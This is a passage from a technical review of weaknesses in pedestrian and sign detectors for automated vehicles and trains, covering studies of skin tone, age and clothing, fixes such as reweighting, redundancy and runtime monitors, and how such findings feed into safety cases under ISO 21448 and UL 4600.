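The main problem is that the sample has too few people. Wilson and colleagues calculate that a score based on 100 people can be wrong by up to 17 points, which is more than the gap between the light-skinned and dark-skinned groups. Confirming a gap of 5 points would take about 12,000 light-skinned and 4,000 dark-skinned people. All eight detectors did worse on the dark-skinned group, but they were tested on the same 100 people, so their agreement doesn't make the sample larger.

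The gap disappeared in the training images, which contain nearly eight times as many dark-skinned people. Wilson and colleagues report this in an appendix, but they write in the main text that the effect persists on the larger set. Excluding occluded people brought back a gap of 3.5 points at the strict threshold, but with 570 dark-skinned people, the error could still be about 7 points by their formula. At an IoU of 0.5, detection scores in the training images were slightly higher for dark-skinned people than for light-skinned people, whether or not occluded people were included.

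### Eight detectors and 591 children

Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) also compared age groups in *Unveiling the Blind Spots*, using 8,311 images from CityPersons, BDD100k and EuroCity Persons, which has separate day and night images from seven European cities. Two annotators labelled the age and gender of people who were at least 50 pixels tall and hardly occluded, and a third person settled disagreements. The two annotators agreed closely, even after allowing for chance agreement. The labels covered 19,524 adults and 591 children.

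The researchers tested four general detectors and four designed for pedestrians, all already trained. The table shows the share of people that each detector missed. The adult figures come from one of the researchers' additional checks, which used a random 80% of the adults.

| Detector | Type | Adults missed | Children missed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | General | 5.2% | 26.1% | 5.0 |
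| Cascade R-CNN | General | 5.1% | 26.6% | 5.2 |
| YOLOX | General | 12.7% | 42.5% | 3.3 |
| RetinaNet | General | 14.3% | 44.3% | 3.1 |
| MGAN | Pedestrian | 33.2% | 46.5% | 1.4 |
| ALFNet | Pedestrian | 36.4% | 53.5% | 1.5 |
| CSP | Pedestrian | 37.5% | 50.4% | 1.3 |
| PRNet | Pedestrian | 44.4% | 61.3% | 1.4 |

With all the adults included, the miss rate is on average 20.14 percentage points higher for children than for adults. In the first version of the paper, children had the higher miss rate in all 32 combinations of detector and dataset, and the difference was statistically significant in 30.

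The table isn't suitable for ranking the detectors, because it gives each miss rate at only one confidence setting and doesn't count false alarms. The ratios also depend on that setting. For example, PRNet missed 44% of the adults, so it could not have missed five times that share of the children.

Li and colleagues attribute the detection gap between children and adults to size. They show that children tend to have smaller bounding boxes than adults, and that missed people tend to have smaller boxes than detected ones. Both would also be true if detectors missed children for some other reason, such as their proportions or their rarity in the training data. Comparing children with adults of the same pixel height would separate these explanations, and the labels and boxes needed for this already exist.

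Li and colleagues labelled only gender and age, so the groups could also differ in pose, which affected the miss rate in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*.

They checked whether the small number of children distorted the result by randomly removing between 20% and 80% of the adults from the test data. The gap hardly changed. But it could not have changed much, because a random sample of adults has the same expected miss rate as all adults. A shortage of children could still matter in the training data, which this check did not change.

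The results for darkness and rain depend on very few children. The age gap grew from 22.45 points by day to 25.48 at night, but the night images show only about 70 children, so chance could easily produce a change of 3 points. The average gap was slightly larger in rain (21.57 points) than in dry weather (21.28), but three of the four pedestrian detectors no longer had a statistically significant gap in rain. All the miss rates for children in rain are multiples of 5%, which suggests that there were only 20 such children.

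### A skin-tone gap that disappeared

The first version of the paper, from August 2023, also reported that the detectors missed dark-skinned people 7.52 points more often than light-skinned people. King's College London put the finding in the headline of a press release, *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023). Li and colleagues later revised the paper and retitled it *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023). In the revised version, the detectors missed light-skinned people 0.44 points more often than dark-skinned people. The age gap barely changed, from 19.67 to 20.14 points.

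Two of the eight detectors produced nearly all of the original gap. YOLOX missed 8.1% of light-skinned and 38.8% of dark-skinned people, and RetinaNet missed 10.8% and 38.8%. The other six had an average gap of 0.2 percentage points. The two figures for dark-skinned people match to two decimal places, so two quite different detectors each missed exactly 306 of the 789 people. In the revised results, the same two detectors miss between 2% and 5% of dark-skinned people at every level of image contrast. The original gap is therefore more likely to be due to an error in processing their output than to skin tone.

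Li and colleagues criticise the study by Wilson and colleagues for using only one dataset, but they took their own skin-tone labels from that study. Their counts (2,724 light-skinned and 789 dark-skinned people) match those for its training images. Their revised result therefore comes from testing different detectors on the same people. Like the appendix by Wilson and colleagues, it shows that detectors find light-skinned and dark-skinned people about equally often.

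A small effect could still have gone unnoticed. For a detector that misses 30% of people, chance alone typically shifts the gap between groups of these sizes by about 2 percentage points. All 3,513 people also appear fairly large in the image, and skin tone could matter more for distant people at night, whose skin tone annotators can't judge reliably.

### Matching pedestrians who differ in one respect

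A simulator avoids the labelling problem because it has an exact record of each pedestrian's properties. In 2021 Gannamaneni, Houben and Akila modified CARLA, a driving simulator, to save this record for everyone in view. They trained a segmentation model, DeepLabv3+, on the simulated images and found that its performance varied with skin colour and with the 3D figure used for the pedestrian.

Even perfect labels don't remove confounders. One pedestrian may appear farther away or behind more parked cars than another. *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals* (Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila, 2023) therefore introduces a method that compares each pedestrian with the most similar one from the other group. The "counterfactual" is how the model would have done if only the property of interest had been different.

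They applied it to 24,424 pedestrians from 7,394 simulated images. For each pedestrian, they had the IoU between the model's output and the true outline, the identity of the figure, and five other properties: distance from the car, visible share of the body, number of visible pixels, area of the box and its horizontal position.

The method starts with the ordinary gap, which is the mean IoU of one figure minus that of another. It then rescales each of the five properties to run from 0 to 1. For every pedestrian in the smaller group, it searches the larger group for the one with the smallest difference

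d = √(d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + d₄² + d₅²),

where d₁ to d₅ are the differences in the five properties. Pairs with d above 0.2 are discarded. The matched gap is the mean difference in IoU over the remaining pairs. If it is close to the ordinary gap, the figure itself is probably responsible. If it is close to zero, the cause is more likely to be the situations in which the figure appears.

For example, suppose one pedestrian is 20 metres away and 90% visible, and another is 30 metres away and 80% visible, but they are otherwise alike. If the distances in the data run from 0 to 100 metres, both scaled differences are 0.1 and d is 0.14, so the pair counts. A pair that differs by 15 metres and 15 percentage points has a d of 0.21, which is too large to count.

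Matching makes sense only if the five properties are related to performance. Gannamaneni and colleagues checked this by pairing pedestrians from the whole dataset. For random pairs, the differences in IoU had a standard deviation of about 0.35. Matching by a single property reduced the standard deviation by up to 13%, and adding more properties reduced it further, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

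They then compared the two figures with the lowest mean IoU, numbers 9 and 23, to the four with the highest. The table shows how many percentage points lower the weak figure scored in each comparison.

| Better figure | Figure 9, ordinary gap | Figure 9, matched gap | Figure 23, ordinary gap | Figure 23, matched gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16.3 | 0.9 | 18.3 | 22.2 |
| 8 | 15.6 | 5.1 | 17.6 | 23.8 |
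| 24 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 19.3 | 22.1 |
| 26 | 18.3 | −2.7 | 20.3 | 24.0 |

The apparent weakness on pedestrian figure 9 mostly disappeared, although a third of the gap to figure 8 remained. The weakness on figure 23 grew slightly, so that figure had been appearing in slightly easier situations than the others.

The matching also showed that figures that usually score well do badly in figure 9's situations. Pedestrians with figure 26 that were matched to figure 9 had a mean IoU of 37.7%, compared with 61.6% for the unmatched ones. More training images of figure 9 would therefore probably not help much. Gannamaneni and colleagues suggest examining the matched and unmatched pedestrians separately to find the real cause.

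Even for figure 23, the result doesn't show which attribute is responsible. A figure combines skin, hair, clothes and body shape, any of which may cause the low score. The cause could also be too few training examples, since figure 23 appears only half as often in the training images as figure 26. But rarity alone isn't enough to cause a low score, because figure 8 is much rarer than figure 9 and scores better. A stricter test would be to draw the same figure twice in the same spot and change only its skin or coat.

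Matching also can't correct for unrecorded properties. Pose and contrast with the background are not among the five recorded properties, and either could differ between figures. In addition, Gannamaneni and colleagues excluded everyone with an IoU of zero, so the results describe how well the model outlined the people it found. They don't show which people it missed entirely, which is the more dangerous failure.

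All the simulated images come from one CARLA town, and the IoUs appear to come from images on which the model trained. The thousands of pedestrians are copies of a small set of figures, so if only a few of these figures have dark skin, any finding about skin colour depends on those few designs. Rendered skin and cloth may also reflect light differently from real skin and cloth, and real cameras add noise and glare. Smajić compared simulated and real pedestrians and showed that a factor can be important in one and irrelevant in the other.

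### Reflective clothing on a test track

*High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes a similarly controlled experiment on real cars by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which tests cars for crash protection. Its researchers drove three 2023 models with automatic emergency braking at 25 mph (40 km/h) towards an adult-sized dummy that crossed the track in the dark.

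The dummy wore black clothes, white clothes, a reflective jacket with black trousers, or black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, in a pattern similar to that on road workers' outfits. The crosswalk was either unlit or lit to 10 or 20 lux. The US government recommends 20 lux. The table shows the average reduction in speed, where 100% means the car stopped in time.

| Car | Light | Black | White | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | Black, high beams |
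|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| | 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% | Not tested |
| | 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% | Not tested |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% | 68% |
| | 10 lux | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% | Not tested |
| | 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% | Not tested |
| Subaru Forester | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82% | Not tested |
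| | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | Not tested |

The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of its runs and the Mazda in 88%, while the Subaru hit it once. Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for the dummy when it wore reflective strips. At 20 lux, the Mazda slowed by 84% for the dummy in plain black clothes, but did not slow when strips were added to them. Since the dummy, its path and the lighting were the same, the strips must have caused the difference.

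The effect of the other clothes depended on the car and the light. The reflective jacket helped the Mazda in the dark and at 10 lux but made it brake less at 20 lux. The Honda never braked for the jacket but braked hard for white clothes at 10 lux. At 20 lux, the Mazda slowed much more for black clothes than for white, so dark clothing was not always worse.

The test measures the whole braking system, so it can't show which part failed. The camera software may not have recognised the dummy as a person, or may have done so too late or with too little confidence for the system to brake. IIHS says it isn't clear why the two cars had trouble with the strips. Its researcher David Kidd says moving strips help human drivers recognise a walking person but probably confused the cars' sensors.

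Before 2024, IIHS had given the Honda its "advanced" rating for avoiding pedestrians at night. The dummies in that standard test wear black shirts and blue trousers. A system can evidently do fairly well with this outfit and still fail completely with one that people wear to be seen.

A second test supports this finding. AASHTO Journal, a transport news publication, reports that the American Automobile Association (AAA) tested four vehicles at the same speed in 2025. They avoided 60% of night-time collisions, compared with none in AAA's 2019 test. The effect of high-visibility clothing ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. The seven vehicles in the two tests are too few to estimate how common the problem is, but the results make it unlikely that the problem is limited to one manufacturer.

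### How strong the case is for each attribute

Clothing is the only one of the three factors with direct evidence of cause and effect, and that evidence is limited to reflective strips on clothing, tested with two car models. The track tests don't support a general rule that dark clothing makes people harder to detect. Weak outlines are a better-supported cause of misses, so a tester should label how sharply a person stands out from the background, not just the colour of their clothes.

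The higher miss rate for children is well established, but its cause is uncertain. The most plausible explanation is their smaller size, since size strongly affects detection in general. A safety engineer has to address the gap even if size explains it, because real children are smaller than adults at the same distance, but the remedy depends on the cause. A higher-resolution camera would help if detectors miss children because they are small, and more training images of children would help if the training data contains too few. Children make up 3% of the people in Li and colleagues' test data, which suggests that ordinary street recordings would supply such images slowly.

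The average gender difference in Li and colleagues' revised results is only 1.19 points. Their first version, which included the faulty-looking YOLOX and RetinaNet results, showed almost no difference by day. At night, all eight detectors missed women more often, by 3.5 points on average. Li and colleagues did not compare women and men of the same size or in similar clothes, so size or clothing could explain the difference.

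Of the three factors, skin tone has the weakest evidence for causing missed pedestrians. The two studies with human labels use the same 3,513 people and show no clear difference in how often detectors find them. The Cityscapes result from the automatic search relies on labels that were wrong nearly half the time. A large effect would be surprising for distant pedestrians in winter clothes, because little skin is visible and the face of a person 50 pixels tall is about 6 pixels high. There could still be an effect at night or in summer clothing. A track test with the same dummy in two skin tones could measure the effect directly, with no need to find and label 16,000 suitable pedestrians.

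## What is done about a known weakness

Once developers have found a weak slice and ruled out chance and bad labels, they can train the model on more examples of it, add another model or sensor, or check the outputs while the vehicle is running. They can also keep the vehicle out of the conditions in which the model fails.

### Training on more of the weak slice

Training reduces a model's total error over all the training examples, and a rare slice contributes little to that total. Developers can make it contribute more by giving its examples extra weight. If a slice makes up 5% of the examples and each of them counts five times as much as the others, its share of the total rises from 5% to

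5 × 0.05 / (5 × 0.05 + 0.95) = 21%,

assuming similar errors on all examples. The share of everything else falls from 95% to 79%, so the model may get worse on the rest.

*GH-ESD* (2025) tested reweighting on bicycles partly hidden by a person in COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs. One copy of a detector trained further on all the bicycle images with equal weights, and another trained with extra weight on images that probably showed a partly hidden bicycle. The second copy had higher average precision and recall for bicycles overall. But reweighting doesn't always close a gap, as Wilson and colleagues found when they tried it for skin tone.

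Extra weight also adds no new examples, and a detector that trains repeatedly on the same ten motorcycles may simply memorise them. Finding more is slow, because BDD100k contains only about one motorcycle at night for every 1,000 cars. *TALISMAN* (Kothawade, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to search unlabelled images for a rare slice, so that people only have to label the promising images.

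A developer supplies three to five images in which the rare object is marked. The detector computes an embedding for each marked object and for many candidate regions in every unlabelled image. The program measures an image's similarity to an example by its best-matching region, so it can find a small motorcycle in an otherwise ordinary street scene. It selects a batch of similar images, people label them, and the detector is retrained from scratch on the larger set. Then the cycle repeats.

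Taking the best match matters because street images contain many objects. Chen and colleagues chose 500 additional KITTI images to fine-tune a detector, but they ranked each image by the detector's average performance on all the objects in it, so one missed pedestrian among ten easy cars would hardly change an image's rank.

Kothawade and colleagues created the shortage themselves in their experiments on BDD100k. Each starting set had about 350 images. In the pedestrian tests, it contained 100 pedestrians without the chosen property (night, rain or highway) and 10 with it. They compared their method with eight others, including random selection. Their method's average precision was about 5 to 14 points higher for motorcycles and bicycles at night, and about 5 to 10 points higher for pedestrians at night, in rain or on highways.

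Performance on the other slices probably did not fall much overall. In the tests with motorcycles and bicycles at night, the mean over all classes on the full test set was 2 to 4 points higher than with the other methods. BDD100k has ten classes, so a gain of 10 points in one class would raise the mean by only one point, and other classes must have gained too. But Kothawade and colleagues don't report the other slices separately, so the mean could hide a loss on motorcycles in rain, for example. They also compare their method with other ways of choosing images, not with the detector before the repair. A detector trained on only 350 images improves with almost any new image. A developer who already has 70,000 labelled images is more likely to face a trade-off between slices.

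The method also needs a large image collection that includes the weak slice, and railways have no such collection for people on the track. Developers can instead generate the missing images, as *SafeFix* (2025) does for slices on which an image classifier fails. Its tests used celebrity portraits and ten ImageNet classes, so they don't show whether generated pedestrians would fix a detector's weakness on real streets. The detector might learn to recognise traces left by the image generator as well as the people in the images.

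More training images won't fix a weakness that isn't caused by a shortage of images. For example, more images labelled like those in RailSem19 would only reinforce the errors on grass between the rails. Training also can't restore an outline that the camera never recorded.

### Why a second detector helps less than it seems

Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of pedestrians. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same person in only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases. But suppose all the misses fall in one slice, such as heavily occluded people, which makes up 20% of cases, and each detector misses half of the people in it. Each still misses 10% overall, but together they miss

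0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5%.

This calculation still assumes that the two detectors' misses within the slice are independent. If both miss the same half, the joint miss rate is 10% and the second detector finds no one the first missed.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, express this through the correlation ρ between the errors of two models. If each model fails with probability p, both fail with probability

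p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

In the example, p is 0.1 and the joint rate is 0.05, so ρ is 0.04 / 0.09 = 0.44. Two detectors with nothing else in common can produce this correlation if the same people are hard for both to detect.

Gottschalk and colleagues measured even higher correlations. They trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters (EMNIST) or objects in tiny photographs (CIFAR10). With the same training data and design, the correlation was 0.71 for letters and 0.73 for photographs. With separate training data and different designs and starting values, it was still 0.58 and 0.65. Almost all of the reduction came from separating the training data.

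The two letter-recognition networks that differed most each had an error rate of about 10.4%. Their errors had a correlation of 0.58, so both were wrong on about 6.5% of the letters, compared with 1.1% if their errors had been independent. The researchers also trained networks to make different errors, which brought the average correlation down to zero but made the individual networks worse. Street images are much harder than letters, and the networks were simple, so these values don't carry over directly to pedestrian detectors.

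Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving the correlation is low enough in a particular vehicle takes about as much data as testing the complete system directly, which is the effort redundancy was supposed to save.

### Five models that missed the same stop sign

In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested whether five detectors together could recognise a stop sign early enough for the car to stop. Two detectors were from the YOLO family and three from the DETR family. The researchers set any confidence below 0.20 to zero, then counted the sign as recognised if the five confidences averaged at least 0.75.

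In one run on a real road, the car approached at 25 mph (40 km/h) while a person stood partly in front of the sign. At that speed, the car needed 19 metres to stop. From 39 down to 19 metres, the five detectors' average confidence was practically zero and they hardly differed, so all of them missed the sign. The average reached 0.75 only at about 13 metres. Even a rule that accepted a detection from any one of the five would have missed the sign at the stopping distance.

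All five detectors were trained on COCO, and training data had the largest effect on shared errors in Gottschalk and colleagues' experiments. The five are therefore less varied than five detectors trained on different data would be. Vassilev and colleagues also tested only stop signs and describe just two runs on real roads, so their study shows that such a joint failure can happen but not how often.

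A different kind of sensor should share fewer weaknesses with a camera than a second camera model does. Lidar sends out its own light, so it can measure the distance to a person in a dark coat at night. Gottschalk and colleagues imitated several sensors by showing networks a three-dimensional digit from different sides. This reduced the correlation between the networks' errors more than varying the training data or network design did, but the errors were still not independent. Heavy rain can impair both lidar and cameras, and neither can detect a child hidden behind a van.

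Adding detectors also causes more false alarms if the vehicle reacts whenever any one of them reports something. Requiring two or more to agree reduces false alarms but loses some of the additional detections.

### Six channels on a freight train

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4 Freight Trains*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) argue that redundancy could let a freight train without any staff on board detect obstacles safely with cameras alone. Their design has three modules, each with one channel that uses a neural network and another that uses conventional image processing. A module reports an obstacle if either channel does. The train brakes as soon as the modules' outputs differ.

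They assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles. If the misses are independent, one module misses 0.04² = 0.16%. They also assume that the train meets an obstacle, or conditions that degrade the images, twice a day. The rate of undetected hazards for all three modules together is then

(2 / 24) × 0.0016³ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour,

or about one in 3 billion hours. The limit they consider tolerable is 10⁻⁷ per hour, one in 10 million hours.

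A modest weak slice would undo this result. Suppose 5% of the obstacles are of a kind that every channel misses half the time, and the channels miss 1.6% of the rest, so that the average is still 4%. Even if the misses are independent within each group, all six channels miss

0.05 × 0.5⁶ = 0.08%

of all obstacles. The rate becomes 6.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, or one in about 15,000 hours, which is 650 times the tolerable limit.

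Gleirscher and colleagues give separate arguments about hardware, weather and software to justify treating the two channels in a module as independent. The channels have separate cameras, processor boards, power supplies and wiring, and do not communicate with each other. Fog, snow or a sandstorm can still affect both cameras. The researchers expect at least one channel to detect this, because successive images would be identical and without recognisable shapes, or would look like random noise. The system then reports a failure and the train makes an emergency stop.

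The two programs may still evaluate images in a similar way. To check this, the researchers propose running both on the same images and using an algorithm to identify the pixels essential to each result. They would then use a chi-squared test, a standard statistical test of independence, to determine whether the two sets of pixels are related. If they are, developers would retrain the network with different data or change its structure. The paper gives no results from this test.

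Even a successful test would not show that the two channels miss obstacles independently. One channel might rely on a person's outline and the other on the texture of their clothes, and darkness can hide both. Counting how often both channels miss the same obstacle would be a more direct test, but it requires many images of obstacles.

The case for independence between the three modules is weaker. They would be trained differently and use different image-recognition software, but the paper proposes no test of their independence. In the experiments with letters and photographs, correlations of about 0.6 remained despite different training data and designs. The conventional channels differ more from a neural network than a second network would, but they also need a visible contrast between the obstacle and the track.

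The calculation also covers only missed obstacles. A false alarm in any of the six channels can stop the train, and the paper doesn't estimate how often this would happen.

### Monitors that check the model while it runs

A runtime monitor is a separate program that checks a model's input image or output during operation. In *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification*, Roßbach and Leuschel (2023) built one for three German railway signs used in shunting (moving trains around a yard). One sign, Sh0, means stop, and the other two allow the train to proceed. All three show two semicircles and differ only in the angle of the semicircles. Mistaking Sh0 for either of the others could send a train onto an occupied track.

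When the detector, YOLOv8, finds a sign, it passes the image, the bounding box and the predicted class to the monitor. The monitor crops the image to the box and looks for two shapes that don't overlap, have nearly the same area and lie at nearly the same angle. That angle must be within 18 degrees of the one expected for the class, which is 0 degrees for Sh0, 45 for Sh1 and 90 for Wn7. If the monitor finds no such pair, it rejects the detection.

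This arrangement helps because engineers can inspect and formally verify a short program with fixed rules much more easily than a neural network. Roßbach and Leuschel had not yet verified their prototype. They tested it with three sizes of YOLOv8 on 28,283 images, which they made by pasting altered pictures of the signs into scenes from train rides.

| YOLOv8 version | False detections, without and with monitor | Correct detections, without and with monitor | Share of signs found, without and with monitor |
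|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 4,597 / 2 | 25,514 / 21,714 | 58% / 50% |
| Small | 3,545 / 3 | 26,790 / 22,831 | 61% / 52% |
| Medium | 5,944 / 0 | 22,728 / 20,460 | 52% / 47% |

The monitor removed nearly all the false detections and took only 0.7 milliseconds per check, but it also rejected 10 to 15% of the correct ones. The danger depends on how the train responds to a rejected sign. If the train ignores it, it can miss a stop sign that the detector had recognised correctly, whereas stopping for every rejected sign only causes delays.

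Roßbach and Leuschel acknowledge that their monitor receives only the signs that the detector finds, so it cannot help with signs the detector misses. The small version of YOLOv8 missed 16,848 of the 43,638 signs. The researchers leave this problem to other measures, such as systematic test cases. Their method is also hard to extend to people, because a pedestrian cannot be defined by two shapes and an angle.

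A monitor can catch some misses by comparing successive images. In Vassilev and colleagues' second real-road run, at 10 mph, the five detectors recognised the stop sign from about 28 metres away. Their average confidence fell from about 0.85 to 0.15 at 10 metres and recovered at 7 metres, just before the stopping distance of 6 metres. A monitor that stores recent detections could keep registering the sign through such a drop, because stop signs don't disappear. It would not have helped in the 25 mph run, where there was no earlier detection to use.

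Other monitors look for signs that the model cannot handle an input, such as low confidence or disagreement between several models. This works only if the model's errors come with such signs. In the run at 25 mph, the five detectors agreed almost perfectly while they were all wrong. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted their test images by how uncertain the two networks were. For pairs with separate training data, the correlation between the networks' errors was roughly 0.25 among the least certain eighth of the images and close to 1 among the images on which the networks were most confident. There are probably few errors in the most confident group, but a monitor that relies on low confidence or disagreement would miss those that both networks make together.

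Flagging unfamiliar images has a similar limit, because a weak slice can consist of familiar images. For example, half-hidden pedestrians are common in CityPersons, but detectors trained on it miss them far more often than they miss other pedestrians.

### Keeping the vehicle out of the weak conditions

If developers can't repair a weakness or compensate for it with another sensor, they can narrow the operational design domain (ODD) to exclude the conditions in which it occurs. Driverless metros have operated this way for decades, with platform doors and secured tracks that keep people away from the trains, so the trains hardly need to detect people. Gleirscher and colleagues limit their freight train to 120 km/h because they found no reliable failure rates for camera-based detection on faster trains.

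Vassilev and colleagues intend their results to help set such limits. They simulated 972 combinations of weather, light and occlusion, then a second set with more extreme conditions. Fog and a low sun or darkness impaired detection most. In one simulated scene with dense fog, a low sun and an altered stop sign, the average confidence was 0.02 at the stopping distance of about 26 metres and reached 0.75 only at 11 to 12 metres.

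A lower speed limit can sometimes replace a ban. With a reaction time of one second on a dry road, their formula for the stopping distance in metres is

s / 3.6 + s² / 187.5,

where s is the speed in km/h. The detectors in the 25 mph run recognised the half-hidden sign at 13 metres, so the car could have stopped in time from about 30 km/h. On a wet road with a third of the friction, the limit would be about 21 km/h.

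But many weak slices can't be excluded in this way. A car in a town will meet children and people behind parked vehicles in every kind of weather. In another simulated scene, the sky was clear but a parked ambulance hid part of the stop sign. The detectors' average confidence was practically zero at the stopping distance, and no rule about fog or darkness would have kept the car out of that situation.

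A restriction also works only if the vehicle can detect when it has reached the limit, which Tesla's driver-assistance software failed to do in the crashes that NHTSA reviewed. The vehicle must also detect the limit in time and measure the right thing. The freight train is meant to detect fog by the absence of any discernible shapes in the image, which describes very dense fog.

Even in much thinner fog, a camera cannot see far enough ahead for a train at 120 km/h to stop in time. If the train brakes at 1 m/s², as in Tagiew's example, it needs 556 metres to stop. In fog with a visibility of 150 metres, the camera would still show the rails and masts nearby, so the image would contain plenty of shapes. A person at 556 metres would retain about 0.002% of their normal contrast and be invisible. The fog monitor would therefore have to estimate how far the camera can see and compare that distance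 with the train's braking distance at its current speed. It would have to do this before the train enters the fog, because a train that starts an emergency stop at the edge of a fog bank would come to rest more than half a kilometre inside it.

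## How the findings serve as evidence in a safety case

Developers who have repaired a weak slice, or worked around it, still have to convince others that the vehicle is safe enough. A safety case does this by dividing one main claim into smaller claims until a test result or an analysis can support each one. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a published safety case for the pedestrian detector of an emergency-braking system, starts from the claim that the detector satisfies its safety requirements in the operational design domain (ODD).

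### From the top claim to a slice

The top and bottom claims in a safety case are easier to write than the claims that connect them. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) quotes an example of each from an earlier template. The top claim is that a vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles, and the bottom claim is that its detector recognises traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them, but nobody can calculate one figure from the other.

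Their own template, ISCaP, connects the two levels with probabilities. For each dangerous situation it multiplies three numbers:

crash risk = exposure × misperception rate × crash rate.

Exposure is how often the situation arises. The misperception rate is how often perception then fails in a way that could cause a crash, and the crash rate is how often such a failure does cause one. ISCaP then splits the misperception rate by conditions that make perception harder, such as darkness or rain:

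misperception rate = sum over all conditions of (share of the condition × misperception rate in it).

Each condition is in effect a slice. The conditions must not overlap, and any situation that fits none of the others goes into a "nominal" condition. A search program's list of weak slices can't be used directly in this formula, because it may include both "occluded" and "occluded at night", and adding their risks would count the same people twice.

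The safety argument for a car in town could run as follows, with every number except the first invented. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) gives 10⁻⁵ accidents per hour as the limit for a vehicle to match the average human driver in Germany. The developers allow a tenth of this, one accident per million hours, for pedestrians whom the car detects too late. They estimate that once every 100 hours a pedestrian enters the car's path and only braking can prevent a collision. They cautiously assume, as Salay and colleagues do in their case study, that every late detection in such an encounter ends in a crash. The car may therefore detect the pedestrian too late in at most 1 of 10,000 such encounters.

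| Condition | Share of encounters | Late detections per 10,000 encounters in this condition | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, in full view | 80% | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Night, in full view | 15% | 1 | 0.15 |
| Day, partly hidden | 4% | 10 | 0.40 |
| Night, partly hidden | 1% | 100 | 1.00 |
| All | 100% | | 1.71 |

The total is 1.71 instead of 1, so the claim fails. Partly hidden people at night account for 1% of encounters but 58% of the risk.

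If the developers add a lidar that detects four out of five of these people in time, the last row falls to 0.20 and the total to 0.91. The claim then holds, with a remaining risk of about one accident in 1.1 million hours. If they restrict the car to daytime instead, the total is 0.67, and the claim holds for a smaller ODD. They don't have to do anything about partly hidden pedestrians in daytime. The car is about six times as likely to detect these pedestrians too late as it is to detect the average pedestrian too late, so they are a weak slice by any usual definition, but the total already includes this risk and the claim still holds.

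A weak slice defeats the safety claim only if its error rate multiplied by its frequency exceeds the risk the argument allows. SliceLine's score also combines error rate and size, but it measures size as the slice's share of the test set. A safety case needs the slice's share of real traffic, which may be quite different from its share of a hand-picked dataset such as Cityscapes.

The lidar also needs its own argument, because the figure of four out of five holds only if the lidar does not fail on the same people as the camera. In *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021) show how easily such an argument can have gaps. Their countermeasure is a cautious step after non-maximum suppression that corrects for imprecisely placed boxes. They first wrote a conventional, semi-formal argument that the step works, then translated it into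 statements for a theorem prover, a program that checks proofs. The proof required claims that the first version had left out. It also exposed limits in Dempster-Shafer rules, which some safety engineers use to combine degrees of belief from several pieces of evidence.

After retraining, developers have to measure the error rates in the table again, including those of slices that passed before, because extra training on one slice can worsen performance on another. The rest of the argument can usually stay, since Salay and colleagues designed ISCaP so that replacing the detector affects only the claims about its error rates. But if a car avoids certain roads because its detector is weak there, the detector also affects exposure.

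### What the standards ask for

Car makers have long used the ISO 26262 standards to deal with faults such as a broken sensor or a programming error. A detector that misses half-hidden pedestrians may have no such fault, because its training produced that behaviour. ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization, 2022), on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers this kind of failure.

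Under ISO 21448, partial occlusion at night can be a triggering condition, and the detector's poor performance in that condition can be a performance insufficiency. Together they lead to a wrong output, in this case a missing bounding box. The missing box, alone or combined with errors in other components, may cause the vehicle to behave dangerously. Harm follows only if someone is in the way and nobody regains control in time. A search for weak slices identifies candidate triggering conditions and performance insufficiencies, but developers have to analyse the later steps separately.

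ISO 21448 also separates known hazardous scenarios from unknown ones and requires an evaluation of the remaining risk from each. Finding a weak slice moves a scenario from the unknown group to the known one. This does not in itself make the vehicle safer, but it lets developers test the scenario and address the weakness. Developers must also set an acceptance criterion based on traffic statistics, such as a maximum accident rate per kilometre. *Towards the Quantitative Verification of Deep Learning for Safe Perception* (2022) describes a method for dividing such a limit into performance targets for individual perception components, much as the table above does. The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 is still current, and ISO began studying a working draft of its successor in July 2026.

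UL 4600, published by the American standards body UL, covers the safety case itself for vehicles that drive without human supervision. The most recent edition is the third, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023). UL describes the standard's requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" and expects design teams to extend its lists of topics to suit their own ODD. A safety case could therefore address every listed topic and still omit the condition that matters most for a particular vehicle.

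The standards overlap, and engineers disagree about what each one covers. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) treats ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as insufficient for cars that drive themselves at least part of the time, and adds UL 4600 and ISO 5083. But ISO 21448 explicitly includes all levels of automation in its scope.

For AI components, Gannamaneni and colleagues cite ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) and similar work on aircraft and railways. They report that these documents stress complete, high-quality data and mostly define completeness in terms of the ODD. This is the researchers' main reason for searching along properties that safety experts have named in advance, since an assessor can check the resulting slices against the ODD.

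### How many pedestrians a test needs

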